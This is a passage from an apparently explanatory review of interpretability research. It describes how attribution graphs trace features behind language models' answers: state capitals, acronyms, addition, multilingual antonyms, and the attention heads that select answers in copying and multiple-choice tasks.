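The "say Austin" feature could be useful because it responds to the combination of the two groups. Direct effects add up, so "Texas" raises the "Austin" logit by the same amount whether or not the question asks for a capital. But "say Austin" has a threshold that neither group can reach alone. Together they activate it, which adds 2 to the logit on top of their direct effects.

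"Say Austin" is thus the last feature on the longest route to the answer, but other routes don't include it, so calling it "the last step before the output" is misleading for the circuit as a whole. "Say a capital" has no single place in the order, because it comes just before the logit on one route and before "say Austin" on another.

It is less certain how much the direct routes matter in Haiku itself. An edge in the graph is direct if no other feature lies between its two ends, but other computation may. Because a CLT feature can contribute to many layers, a direct edge from "Texas" to "Austin" may represent computation by MLPs in several later layers of the original model, and some of that computation could resemble a "say Austin" step. Also, if the model has a late "say Austin" mechanism that the transcoder's features fail to capture, its contribution appears as an error node, which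 the graph can't connect to "Texas".

A better test of the bottleneck idea would set only the "say Austin" features to zero and measure how much of Austin's lead over other tokens remains. This test would still underestimate the features' importance if the transcoder had found only some of them. Even so, the graph is good evidence that the bottleneck idea is too simple to describe the replacement model, and Haiku's own circuit is unlikely to be simpler.

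### How the basketball circuit compares

On the Michael Jordan prompt, the model also combines a kind of answer (a sport) with its content (basketball). In Ameisen and colleagues' diagram, however, the "say a sport" and basketball paths meet only at the logits, with no "say basketball" group to combine them first.

Adding the two paths' effects on the logits is enough to combine them here. Suppose "say a sport" raises the logits of "basketball" and "football" by 2 each. The odds between the two sports don't change, but both become more likely relative to words that aren't sports. The basketball features on the other path separate the two by raising "basketball" and lowering "football".

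The Jordan graph may differ from the Dallas graph because the questions differ. "Basketball" is both what the model recalls about Jordan and the word it has to output, so a feature for the topic can raise the right logit by itself. In the Dallas question, "Texas" is not the answer, and the model has to combine it with the request for a capital. But the graphs also come from different models and transcoders, and researchers grouped the features by hand, so any of these factors could explain the missing "say basketball" group.

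In both circuits, inhibiting one branch has comparatively little effect on the other. In the Dallas circuit, however, inhibiting either branch also weakens a shared group of features, "say Austin", before the effect reaches the output.

Some routes in the basketball graph skip output features. "Michael Jordan" and a group for phrases such as "sport of" and "game of" each have a direct edge to the "basketball" logit. Ameisen and colleagues explain these edges as effects that pass only through attention heads. A head can copy information from "Jordan" to "of" and, as it does so, transform it into a vector that lines up with the unembedding of "basketball". No MLP feature is needed to get from the person to the sport, and then from the sport to the word. Ameisen and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier finding by Batson and colleagues.

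The shortcut in the Dallas graph skips the intermediate fact but still ends in a "say X" feature, whereas the direct route in the basketball graph skips the "say X" feature. A circuit can thus leave out a step in the reasoning or a step in producing the word, and an analysis that looks only at "say X" features would miss the second kind of shortcut.

### The same questions in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, so outside researchers can't repeat the original experiments on it. They have applied similar methods to smaller open models. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors from five organisations, reports that this work reproduced many of the earlier findings. The graphs made sense overall but had missing pieces and parts that nobody could interpret. Error nodes were often too common to trace the important circuits.

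The most thorough replication of the Dallas circuit uses neurons instead of trained features. Arora and colleagues traced neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 50 questions about state capitals. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. Using automatically generated descriptions of these neurons, they picked out 23 that seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into the groups Lindsey and colleagues had used for Haiku. The table numbers the model's 32 layers from 0 to 31.

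| Group | Number of neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| "Capital" | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| "State" | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| "Dallas" | 2 | 0, 5 |
| "Texas" | 2 | 6, 21 |
| "Say a capital" | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| "Say Austin" | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

The neurons' order broadly matches that of the Haiku circuit. A "Texas" neuron is active soon after the "Dallas" neurons, the "say a capital" neurons are in the second half of the model, and the "say Austin" neurons are in the last two layers. The similarity between the groups is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers knew the earlier categories and labelled fewer than a tenth of the neurons. Arora and colleagues traced back from the sum of the five highest logits, so a neuron could score highly by raising several leading answers together, even if it did nothing to favour "Austin" over the rest.

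Their interventions provide more independent support. For each group, they multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor between −4 and 4 and checked the model's top prediction. Scaling any group except "state" could change the prediction, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states, much as inhibiting "Dallas" did in Haiku.

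One neuron in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, had a surprisingly large effect. Its automatic description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues set the neuron's activation to values between zero and twice its usual level on all 50 questions. For most questions, changing this neuron alone could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

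Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals in its hidden activations. The result also fits a narrower role for the neuron, which may signal that the answer should be a capital while other units work out which one. On this reading, "Texas" is both a step towards the answer and the model's second choice of answer, so the model falls back on it when the signal is too weak.

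Gemma-2-2B seems to have a similar runner-up. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, traced a version of the Dallas question with a cross-layer transcoder and sorted the features automatically by their activity on related prompts. The graph had a "say Austin" group and a much weaker "say Texas" group. So a "say X" feature can be active for a word the model doesn't say, in this case the intermediate answer.

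Birardi then compared 39 features from the Dallas graph with the features in the graph for the same question about Oakland. Twenty-five had a match in the Oakland graph, and their average layer was 6.3 out of 26. The 14 without a match had an average layer of 16.4 and were mostly output features such as "say Austin". This agrees with the Haiku swap, in which much of the circuit could stay the same while the state and the capital changed.

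The comparison covers one pair of prompts, and Birardi ran no interventions, so it can't show that the unmatched features produce the answer. Part of the conclusion also follows from the sorting rules, because a feature could count as a "say X" feature only from layer 7 onwards, and being in a later layer raised its score. The comparison between matched and unmatched features is less vulnerable to this problem because the matching didn't use these labels.

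Similar labels can make two graphs look more alike than they are. Birardi's "say capital" feature, in layer 20 of Gemma, is active on words such as "is" and "the", and most active just before the word "capital". The firing test therefore suggests that it helps the model say "capital". Haiku's "say a capital" features instead promote the names of capitals, such as "Austin" and "Sacramento". Listing the tokens that the Gemma feature promotes would allow a better comparison than relying on its name.

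A circuit diagram with a few labelled boxes can describe a real route to the answer and still omit about half of what affects it. In Birardi's full Gemma graph for the Dallas prompt, features carried 72% of the influence from the input to the answer, and error nodes accounted for most of the rest. After Birardi reduced the graph to the selected features, those features carried 57%. For a Michael Jordan prompt, the figures were 69% and 49%.

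Researchers can now repeat the basketball case as well, using the open-source software that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present in *circuit-tracer*, with the Jordan prompt as a worked example. The software builds graphs and runs interventions on models of up to 14 billion parameters. By default, it traces back from the top logits that together cover 95% of the probability, up to a limit of ten. A user can also trace the difference between two logits, which is useful for studying output features because it can separate a feature that raises every sport from one that favours basketball over football.

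None of these graphs shows why the model attends to "Dallas" when it reaches "is". An extension by the research group OpenMOSS adds attention features to the graph as nodes. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such tools, has used this extension to redraw the Dallas graph for Qwen3-1.7B. An edge like the shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" can then pass through an attention feature, which researchers can label and test like any other node.

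## Answers assembled from partial constraints: acronyms, sums and the language of the reply

In the Dallas circuit, "Texas" and "say a capital" each fit several answers, but only "Austin" fits both. Constraints can be much narrower, such as the second letter of a token or the last digit of a number. When several output features each specify one such property, their effects on the logits add up, and the token with all the properties gets the highest logit. Acronyms and sums make this easy to study because their constraints are simple to tell apart.

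### Three letters in one token

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it predicted "DAG" with 99% probability. The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the acronym. The model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, writes capitals as a special marker followed by lower-case pieces. Because "dag" is a single piece, the model has to predict all three letters at once.

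The graph has a path from each of the three words. Three features are active at "Digital", each for the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters here. Attention heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it activates features that promote tokens starting with D, which the researchers call "say D_" features. In the same way, "Analytics" activates "say _A", for an A in second place, and "Group" activates features for a G. "National" has little influence on the logit. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph doesn't show.

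Features for combinations of letters are in later layers than features for single letters. The "say D_" features are in layers 11 to 13 and "say _A" is in layer 13, while "say DA_" is in layer 15 and "say DAG" is in layer 16. Ameisen and colleagues list the inputs to a "say DAG" feature in the interactive version of the graph. The table gives the six largest positive inputs and the largest negative one, on the interface's scale.

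| Input to "say DAG" | Layer | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|
| "Say D_" | 11 | +0.068 |
| "Say _A" | 13 | +0.065 |
| "Say DA_" | 15 | +0.058 |
| "Say _G" | 13 | +0.049 |
| "Say _G" | 15 | +0.043 |
| "Say _DA_" (in the "say DA_" group) | 15 | +0.042 |
| "n" at the start of a word | 1 | −0.153 |

Every letter contributes to the answer, and no single letter dominates. The strongest single input works against the answer, perhaps because few words that begin with "n" continue with "dag", and the letter features outweigh it only in combination.

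The groups don't form a strict sequence, though. The "say _DA_" feature gets its two largest inputs directly from first-layer features for "Digital" and "Analytics", with smaller ones from "say D_" and "say _A". Its edges to the "dag" logit and to "say DAG" are equally large, at 0.042 each. Its largest edge, at 0.118, goes to a layer 17 feature that promotes tokens starting with D, mostly those starting with DA. So a feature for part of the answer can come after the feature for the whole answer.

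To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activations of one group of features at a time in the model itself. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its letter, and reversing those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". Reversing those for "Group" cut the probability of "DAG" from 99% to 1%. "ADA" became the most likely output at 85%, followed by "DAM" at 4% and "DAN" at 3%.

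"DAM" and "DAN" are what you would expect if the model had lost only the constraint on the third letter. "ADA" is more surprising because its D is in the wrong place. The "say _DA_" feature offers a partial explanation. The token it promotes most is "da", followed by "ada", while "dag" is only tenth, so it promotes the pair "DA" wherever it falls in the token. That would favour "ADA" once "Group" was reducing support for the G, but it doesn't explain why the "say D_" features didn't rule "ADA" out.

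Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" on its own barely changed the "DAG" logit. "Say _A" is a single feature, while the "say D_" group has six features, and much of the influence of "say _A" passes through "say DA_". When the researchers set "say _A" to −5 times its usual activation, they did see an effect. A feature can therefore have a clear role in the circuit even if reversing it doesn't change the answer.

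Ameisen and colleagues also measured where "Analytics" has its effect. They set its features to a large negative multiple across a range of layers, starting at layer 1 and ending later each time. These interventions block knock-on effects inside their range, so letter features there can't change in response. If "Analytics" mattered mainly through the letter features, the effect on the answer should level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range grew to include them. As expected in that case, the interventions were most effective when they stopped before the letter features. "Analytics" also has a direct edge to the logit, but most of its influence goes through output features.

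### Two routes to 95

Ameisen and colleagues traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The number 95 is a single token, so the model has to produce both digits at once. It can't use the school method of writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

There are only 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99, so researchers could run all of them, which they couldn't do with ordinary text. They plotted each feature's activity at the "=" sign on a 100 × 100 grid. A feature that responds to one of the two numbers appears as horizontal or vertical stripes, and a feature that responds to the sum appears as diagonal stripes. Features that respond to particular pairs, such as any number ending in 6 plus any number ending in 9, appear as isolated points or a regular grid of points. The researchers call these lookup table features because together they work like a memorised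 addition table.

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths, one that computes the last digit exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. The notation "_6" means any number ending in 6.

| Stage | Ones-digit route | Magnitude route |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the inputs | "_6", "_9" | "about 30", "about 59" |
| Number to add | "add _9" | "add about 57" |
| Lookup table | "_6 + _9" | "about 36 + about 60" |
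| Property of the sum | "ends in 5" | "about 92" |

The ones-digit route only narrows the answer to numbers ending in 5, and the magnitude route's estimate of 92 is off by 3. Together they identify the answer, because 95 is the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92, so the magnitude route needs to be accurate only to within about 5. The two routes combine in a feature for sums ending in 95, which promotes the output "95". Ameisen and colleagues report that almost none of the features represent the full answer until the very last layers.

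The lookup table step may look unnecessary, since a feature for sums ending in 5 could in principle take its input from the two numbers directly. In fact a single feature can't do this. Before its threshold, a feature's input from two numbers a and b is the sum of a part that depends on a and a part that depends on b:

f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c

It follows that

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

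because both sides contain the same four parts. A feature for "the sum is 5" must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left are above the threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too, and the feature will also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which is wrong. The model needs an intermediate step that responds to particular pairs. A later feature can then collect 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and the other pairs whose sum ends in 5.

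These features were hard to label from ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for an "ends in 5" feature because a number ending in 5 tended to follow it. The grid of sums showed that it was not active for 7 + 8. The feature also directly raises the logits of numbers ending in 5, so it could pass both the logit test and the firing test for an output feature, even though its main role is to recognise a pair of inputs.

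### How the votes add up

An invented example shows how two vague constraints can single out one number. Suppose the 100 tokens from "0" to "99" start with equal logits. The ones-digit route adds 3 to the logit of every number ending in 5, and the magnitude route adds 3 to every number from 88 to 97. Only 95 gets both increases, for a total of 6. Another 18 numbers, nine from each route, get an increase of 3.

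| Numbers | How many | Logit gained | exp(logit gained) | Probability of each | Probability together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 6 | 403.4 | 47.7% | 47.7% |
| Match one constraint | 18 | 3 | 20.1 | 2.4% | 42.7% |
| Match neither | 81 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 9.6% |

The logit of 95 rises by 6, and the logit of a rival that matches one constraint rises by 3. This difference of 3 makes 95 about 20 (e³) times as likely as that rival. It is about 400 times as likely as a number that matches neither constraint. The two routes can work independently and still make their overlap stand out.

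However, the probability of "95" is still only 47.7% because it has so many rivals. If a feature that responds to the combination, in this case sums ending in 95, adds another 3 to the logit of "95" alone, the probability rises to 94.8%. The "say Austin" feature does the same job in the Dallas circuit.

In the example, removing the ones-digit votes would leave the ten numbers from 88 to 97 tied at about 7% each. Haiku behaved similarly when Ameisen and colleagues set the "_6 + _9" features to negative values: its predictions spread over a range of about five numbers. Doing the same to the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them over a wider range.

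The researchers also suppressed features closer to the input. Suppressing the ones-digit feature for either number suppressed the rest of the ones-digit route, including "ends in 5", but left the magnitude route mostly intact. Suppressing the low-precision features for either number weakened the magnitude route but did not affect the ones digit. The two routes can therefore fail separately, like the two branches of the Dallas circuit.

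But simply adding up the features' effects doesn't explain all the results. When the researchers suppressed the feature for the 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98 instead of splitting its probability among several numbers in the nineties. The tens digit was unchanged, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the 9 should have produced 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. When the feature for the 6 is set to a negative value, the remaining "add _9" feature may help to activate a different entry in the lookup table. A negative value is also an unusual input, which might favour some other digit by accident.

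### Is this how models generally add?

Before these graphs, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Nikankin and colleagues, described arithmetic in several open models as a "bag of heuristics", or a combination of rough rules. In their account, individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers or the result and promote the results that match. They sorted the important neurons for each of the four basic operations by these patterns, but some neurons that affected the answer fitted none of them. Haiku's features include similar rules, and the graph also shows rules about the inputs feeding more specific rules about the sum.

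Kantamneni and Tegmark started instead from how models represent numbers in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They found a few directions that track a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Keeping only these directions preserved much of the models' performance. They proposed that a model adds the remainders separately, like moving the hands of different-sized clocks, and that the results reinforce each other at the right answer. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, so Haiku's ones-digit route could be how a transcoder represents one of these clocks. Some of Haiku's features, such as those for numbers that start with 95, are harder to explain this way.

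The two descriptions may be compatible, and in both, several partial results combine to produce the answer. Neither relies on transcoders, so the separation of roles in Haiku's graph is unlikely to be just an artifact of how researchers train transcoders.

### The same features in a citation

Lindsey and colleagues found that the "_6 + _9" feature is also active where a text calls for addition without a plus sign, which suggests that it does addition in general. Their examples include tables of astronomical measurements, a column of rising costs and academic citations. One citation read "Polymer, 36, 837, 1", and Haiku completed the year with "995". The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. In the graph, features for the journal's founding date combined with the features for 36 + 59 to activate output features for "99" and "995".

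The researchers then changed the lookup feature and recorded the most likely continuations.

| Change | Top three continuations |
|---|---|
| None | 995 (98.6%), 994 (0.4%), four others at 0.1% each |
| "_6 + _9" reversed at twice its usual strength | 997 (54.8%), 993 (22.2%), 998 (8.5%) |
| "_6 + _9" replaced with "_9 + _9" | 998 (66.6%), 995 (18.2%), 997 (7.2%) |

When the researchers reversed the ones-digit constraint, the model still placed the year in the 1990s but got the last digit wrong. When they substituted the lookup feature for 9 + 9, the last digit changed to 8, the ones digit of 18. This is more convincing than the answer of 98 in the addition prompt, because the researchers chose a particular pair of digits and the model produced the matching last digit.

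The lookup feature has only a weak direct effect on the output here. Most of its influence passes through the sum and output features. This makes sense when the output is a year, because the model has to turn a general preference for numbers ending in 5 into a preference for one three-digit token.

### A result that isn't the answer

Sometimes a model has to compute a number as an intermediate step without outputting it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model correctly completed with 27. In the graph, a "4 + 5" lookup feature directly raises the logit of "9", just as it would if the sum were the whole question. It also activates features that use 9 as an input to the multiplication. These activate a "3 × 9" lookup feature, which promotes "27" along with features for multiplying by 3 and for multiples of 9.

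The model therefore promotes "9" as an output too early. Another group of features responds to the type of expression, a sum that will then be multiplied. This group strengthens the two lookup features and activates a feature that represents 9 as an intermediate step. The intermediate-step feature suppresses the token "9" more than any other, so it might cancel the early promotion.

Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because the suppression is weak on this prompt. The strongest negative inputs to the "9" logit come from error nodes, so much of the suppression may come from computation that the transcoder failed to capture. The model may not need much suppression. If one source adds 3 to the "9" logit and several sources add a total of 6 to the "27" logit, "27" is about 20 times as likely even without suppression, other things being equal.

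The example complicates the division between selecting features and output features. The "4 + 5" feature helps select the final answer, but it also directly raises the logit of a number that the model doesn't output. Someone who looked only at the tokens it promotes would think it makes the right answer less likely, but the multiplication depends on it.

### One answer in three languages

The language of a reply is another constraint, and it can be independent of the rest of the answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the unfinished sentence 'The opposite of "small" is', followed by an opening quotation mark, in English, French and Chinese. The model answered "large" in English, "grand" in French and the Chinese word for "big".

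The three graphs had similar features for the meaning of the sentence. One group represents smallness, another antonyms, and a third, "say large", promotes words for "large" in several languages. Of the 27 features in these multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. The antonym features appear to lead to "say large" by changing attention patterns. These graphs leave out effects of that kind, and a later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an attempt to decompose them.

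Other features represent the language, such as those that respond to an opening quotation mark in French or to the beginning of a French document. Together with the shared "say large" features, they activate an output feature for a word in a specific language, such as "say large" in French. Selecting "grand" requires both inputs, because the meaning also fits "large" and the Chinese word, and the language also fits most of the French vocabulary.

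If this is right, researchers should be able to change the operation (finding an antonym), the operand (the word "small") and the language one at a time. Lindsey and colleagues made all three edits in each language. To change the operation, they suppressed the antonym features at the end of the prompt and activated synonym features. To change the operand, they suppressed the size features at the word "small" and activated temperature features from a prompt with "hot" in its place. To change the language, they swapped the early features that identify it. The table gives the answers. Chinese words are translated, and where the next token was only the beginning of a word, the rest is in brackets.

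| Edit | English prompt | French prompt | Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | large | grand | "big" in Chinese |
| Antonym to synonym | little | min[uscule] | "tiny" in Chinese |
| "Small" to "hot" | cold | f[roid] | "cold" in Chinese |
| Language | "big" in Chinese | big | grand |

Each edit changed one aspect of the answer and kept the other two. The features for synonyms and for heat came from English prompts but worked in French and Chinese, which is strong evidence that the model uses them in all three languages. After the language edit, the French prompt produced "big", while the original English prompt had produced "large", so more than one word can fit the same meaning and language.

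The edits varied widely in strength. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation on the synonym prompt, and the answer didn't change until about four times. The language edit also used a factor of six, while a factor of 1.5 was enough for the operand. As in the Dallas circuit, interventions as strong as the synonym and language edits are weak evidence of how much the features contribute in an ordinary sentence.

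Lindsey and colleagues found the same arrangement in other translated prompts, about the colour of aubergines, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. The shared features they judged important in each made up 0.8–2.6% of the nodes in the graph but carried 10–58% of the paths, depending on the prompt and language.

### English as the default

A model can share features between languages and still treat those languages differently. Earlier researchers disagreed about the role of English. Schut and colleagues found evidence that models favour English representations, while Wendler and colleagues argued that the representations are multilingual but closest to English. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku treats languages differently mainly in the steps leading to its output.

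The shared "say large" features often have a stronger direct effect on "large" or "big" than on the equivalent words in other languages. Those words rely more on output features specific to their language. A French answer therefore depends more than an English one on an extra step between the meaning and the logit.

The cues for French and Chinese activate the output features for those languages. The English quotation-mark features, however, have only a weak and mixed direct effect on the English "say large" features, and act mostly by suppressing features that would interfere with the English answer. For instance, the strongest negative edge from one quotation-mark feature goes to a feature that promotes "large" in French and related languages and lowers the logit of "large" in English.

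Lindsey and colleagues conclude that English is the default output language, which other languages have to override. The edges in the graphs support this, but they come from a small number of prompts. A more direct test would be to suppress all language cues and check whether the model answers in English.

### From meanings back to tokens

The two French answers with brackets in the table point to another job of late output features. The French for "cold" is "froid", but Haiku's vocabulary splits it into pieces, the first of which is "f". To produce the word in a French sentence, something must connect the feature for coldness to the token "f". Researchers call this step retokenization. It is the reverse of detokenization, in which early layers combine the pieces of a word into a representation of its meaning. In the French prompt, the word "contraire" ("opposite") is split into "contr" and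 "aire", which together activate features for the idea of an opposite.

A model can therefore process a sequence of tokens in three stages. Early features combine the tokens, middle features work with meanings, and late features determine the next token.

To see whether Haiku's layers follow this pattern, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on a range of topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer, they listed the features active anywhere in a paragraph and those active anywhere in its translation. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. A paragraph with 60 active features and a translation with 50, with 10 in common, would score 10 / 100 = 0.1. As a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

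Features overlapped little between languages at the beginning and end of the model and more in the middle. They overlapped more in Haiku than in the smaller 18-layer model, and the difference was greatest between languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. The low overlap at the end is consistent with retokenization, but late features would also differ between languages if they stood for whole words, such as "grand", regardless of how the tokenizer splits them.

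The "say DAG" feature from the acronym circuit is better evidence that some output features work with tokens. Ameisen and colleagues show the texts that activate it most, and few of them involve acronyms. They include the Dutch word "Zondag" (Sunday), the name of the Swedish parliament, the "Riksdag", and a museum named after the painter Mesdag. In each case, the next token is "dag". Features for initial letters activate the "say DAG" feature on the acronym prompt, while features for the days of the week presumably activate it in a Dutch newspaper, so the two uses have only the spelling in common.

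An output feature can be hard to recognise when the words it promotes are split into several tokens. One of the "say a sport" features in the basketball circuit promotes the token "lac", the beginning of "lacrosse". Ameisen and colleagues also found that this feature was often active where the name of a sport would have been a plausible next word but didn't actually follow. To find out what such a feature promotes, a researcher has to work out which words the tokens begin, and a fragment as short as "f" could begin hundreds.

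## When attention makes the choice: copying and multiple-choice questions

The answers "Austin" and "95" don't appear in their prompts, and the attribution graphs include many of the features that select them. But sometimes the answer is already in the prompt, and the model only has to copy it from the right place. The model then selects the answer by attending to one position rather than another. Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they leave this selection out.

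### The two halves of an attention head

A head's query–key (QK) circuit produces its attention pattern, and its output–value (OV) circuit determines what it moves from each position. If x is the residual stream vector at the current position and zⱼ is the vector at position j, the head computes

sⱼ = (W_Q x) · (W_K zⱼ) / √d

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

output = Σⱼ αⱼ W_OV zⱼ

Here W_Q x is the query, W_K zⱼ is the key for position j, and d is the number of entries in each. The first line computes a score for each position, and the second applies the softmax to turn these scores into attention weights. If three positions have scores of 4, 1 and 1, the first has an attention weight of 91%.

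The QK and OV circuits use different matrices, so an attention head can select a position because of one property and move information about another. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the QK circuit as the half that people can already read, since they can plot the attention pattern. The plot shows where a head attends, but it doesn't show which properties of the text made it attend there.

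### From X to "say X"

In Anthropic's July 2025 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary ideas, Chris Olah describes several kinds of attention head as maps between features. For any feature X, prev(X) is a feature for "the previous token was X", and say(X) is a feature that makes the model output X.

| Kind of head | Where it attends | What its OV circuit does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | The token just before the current one | Turns X into prev(X) |
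| Copying head | Depends on the head | Turns X into say(X) |
| Induction head | A token that followed an earlier copy of the current token | Turns X into say(X) |

In a small model, researchers can check whether an attention head copies tokens by multiplying the embedding, OV and unembedding matrices. The result has one entry for every pair of tokens, and each entry measures how much attending to the first token raises the logit of the second. In a copying head, the largest entries should be those that pair a token with itself.

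Olah's account applies to the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In a simple two-layer model, a previous-token head would first add prev(Aunt) to the residual stream at "Sally". An induction head at the second "Aunt" would then match the current word with prev(Aunt), attend to "Sally" and turn the "Sally" feature into "say Sally".

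In Haiku's attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues found edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the "Sally" logit, but nothing that explained why the model attended to "Sally". They acknowledge that this is arguably a step backwards, because older methods could explain induction in small models.

### Tracing attention to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover the missing step. An attention score is a product of two vectors, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Suppose the current position has features with activations aᵢ and directions vᵢ, and the earlier position has features with activations bⱼ and directions vⱼ. Leaving out the scaling by √d, the score is

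s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢᵀ W_QK vⱼ) + bias and error terms

where W_QK combines the query and key matrices. Each term measures how much one query-side feature and one key-side feature together raise or lower the score.

Researchers also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. This is difficult in a transcoder graph because information can pass between two features through many sequences of heads. With ten heads per layer, a path across five layers can use any one of the heads or none at each layer, which gives 11⁵, or about 161,000, combinations. Kamath and colleagues avoided this problem by using features of the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer. They could then calculate each head's share of an edge, which they call its head loading. However, effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so an explanation may apply only to the prompt it came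 from.

In the Sally case, a small set of heads carries the name to the "say Sally" features. Kamath and colleagues found that these heads favour names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, they reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the calculation of these heads' attention scores, so the information the heads could copy from "Sally" was unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the features help select the name, separately from any role in producing it.

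The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending to the name. When they fixed the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

They also found that another group of heads first copies "Aunt" to the position of "Sally" as a "last token was Aunt" feature. These heads' attention scores depend mainly on "first name" features at "Sally" and features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", at the word before.

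Several independent factors can also make one head attend to a word. When the aunt's name is "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", Haiku continues with "Sue". The table gives invented scores for the two main kinds of match that Kamath and colleagues found.

| Feature at the second "Mary" | With "token after Mary" at "Sue" | With "name of aunt or uncle" at "Sue" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
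| "Name of aunt or uncle" | 0 | 2 |

If the head compared the positions along only one direction, each row would be a multiple of the other, and the two zeros would be impossible. These cross terms are nearly absent in Haiku, so the head makes at least two separate comparisons.

The match can be much looser than a repeated word. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head that attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. The QK circuit matches the vowel sounds, while the OV circuit turns a "current token is a line break" feature into a "say line break" feature, just as in literal copying. The output feature alone doesn't show that rhyme was the reason for the choice.

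Other heads transform the information they move. In the French antonym prompt, a limited set of heads connects features for "small" with features for "large". Kamath and colleagues found that "opposite" features on the query side help direct these heads' attention. When they inhibited those features, the model predicted "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". This supports the idea that the "opposite" features work by changing attention patterns.

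### How the model chooses "B"

In a multiple-choice question, selecting an answer is separate from saying it, because the model has to output a letter unrelated to the answer's meaning. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options 1776 (A), 1945 (B) and 1865 (C), and it answered "B".

In the original graph, the paths to this answer lead back to "B" features in the prompt and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". Some pass through a "say B" feature, which explains how the choice became a letter. None of the paths explains how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. The same "say B" feature could be active if the model had guessed or simply preferred the second option.

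Ameisen and colleagues found three "correct answer" features that seemed to be active on the right option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. For an example where the correct option is B, 1945, the researchers proposed that the model marks "1945" as correct and copies the letter B to the same position, so that a head at the end of the prompt can attend there and retrieve the letter. They also considered that the model might use a shared label to link "B" with "1945" and attend directly to the letter.

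Kamath and colleagues then traced the attention scores of the heads involved. These heads generally tend to attend to positions with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when a query-side feature indicates that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. To test this mechanism, the researchers suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B, in some cases while activating them on A or C. They made these changes only on the key side, where the features affect attention, and report that the results supported the mechanism.

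These features seem to receive input from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features for the question, but error nodes hide much of how information from the question reaches the option. The method therefore explains how the model uses the judgement that 1945 is correct better than how it makes that judgement.

### Choosing an option before choosing a letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found a similar separation without using trained features. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. They used the probes to identify the winning option at several points after the model had processed all four options.

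To distinguish an option from its letter, the researchers shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order. At the line break after the last option, probes in the middle layers could identify the position of the winning option but not its new letter. Just before the answer, probes in late layers could identify the letter but no longer the position. This suggests that the model first selects an option and only later links it to a letter.

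A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so Wong and colleagues also intervened. They used pairs of prompts in which the right answer had different letters. In one prompt, they changed the activations at the line breaks after the relevant options along a single "correctness" direction, to match the options with the same letters in the other prompt. They measured the effect as

(patched logit − original logit) / (target logit − original logit)

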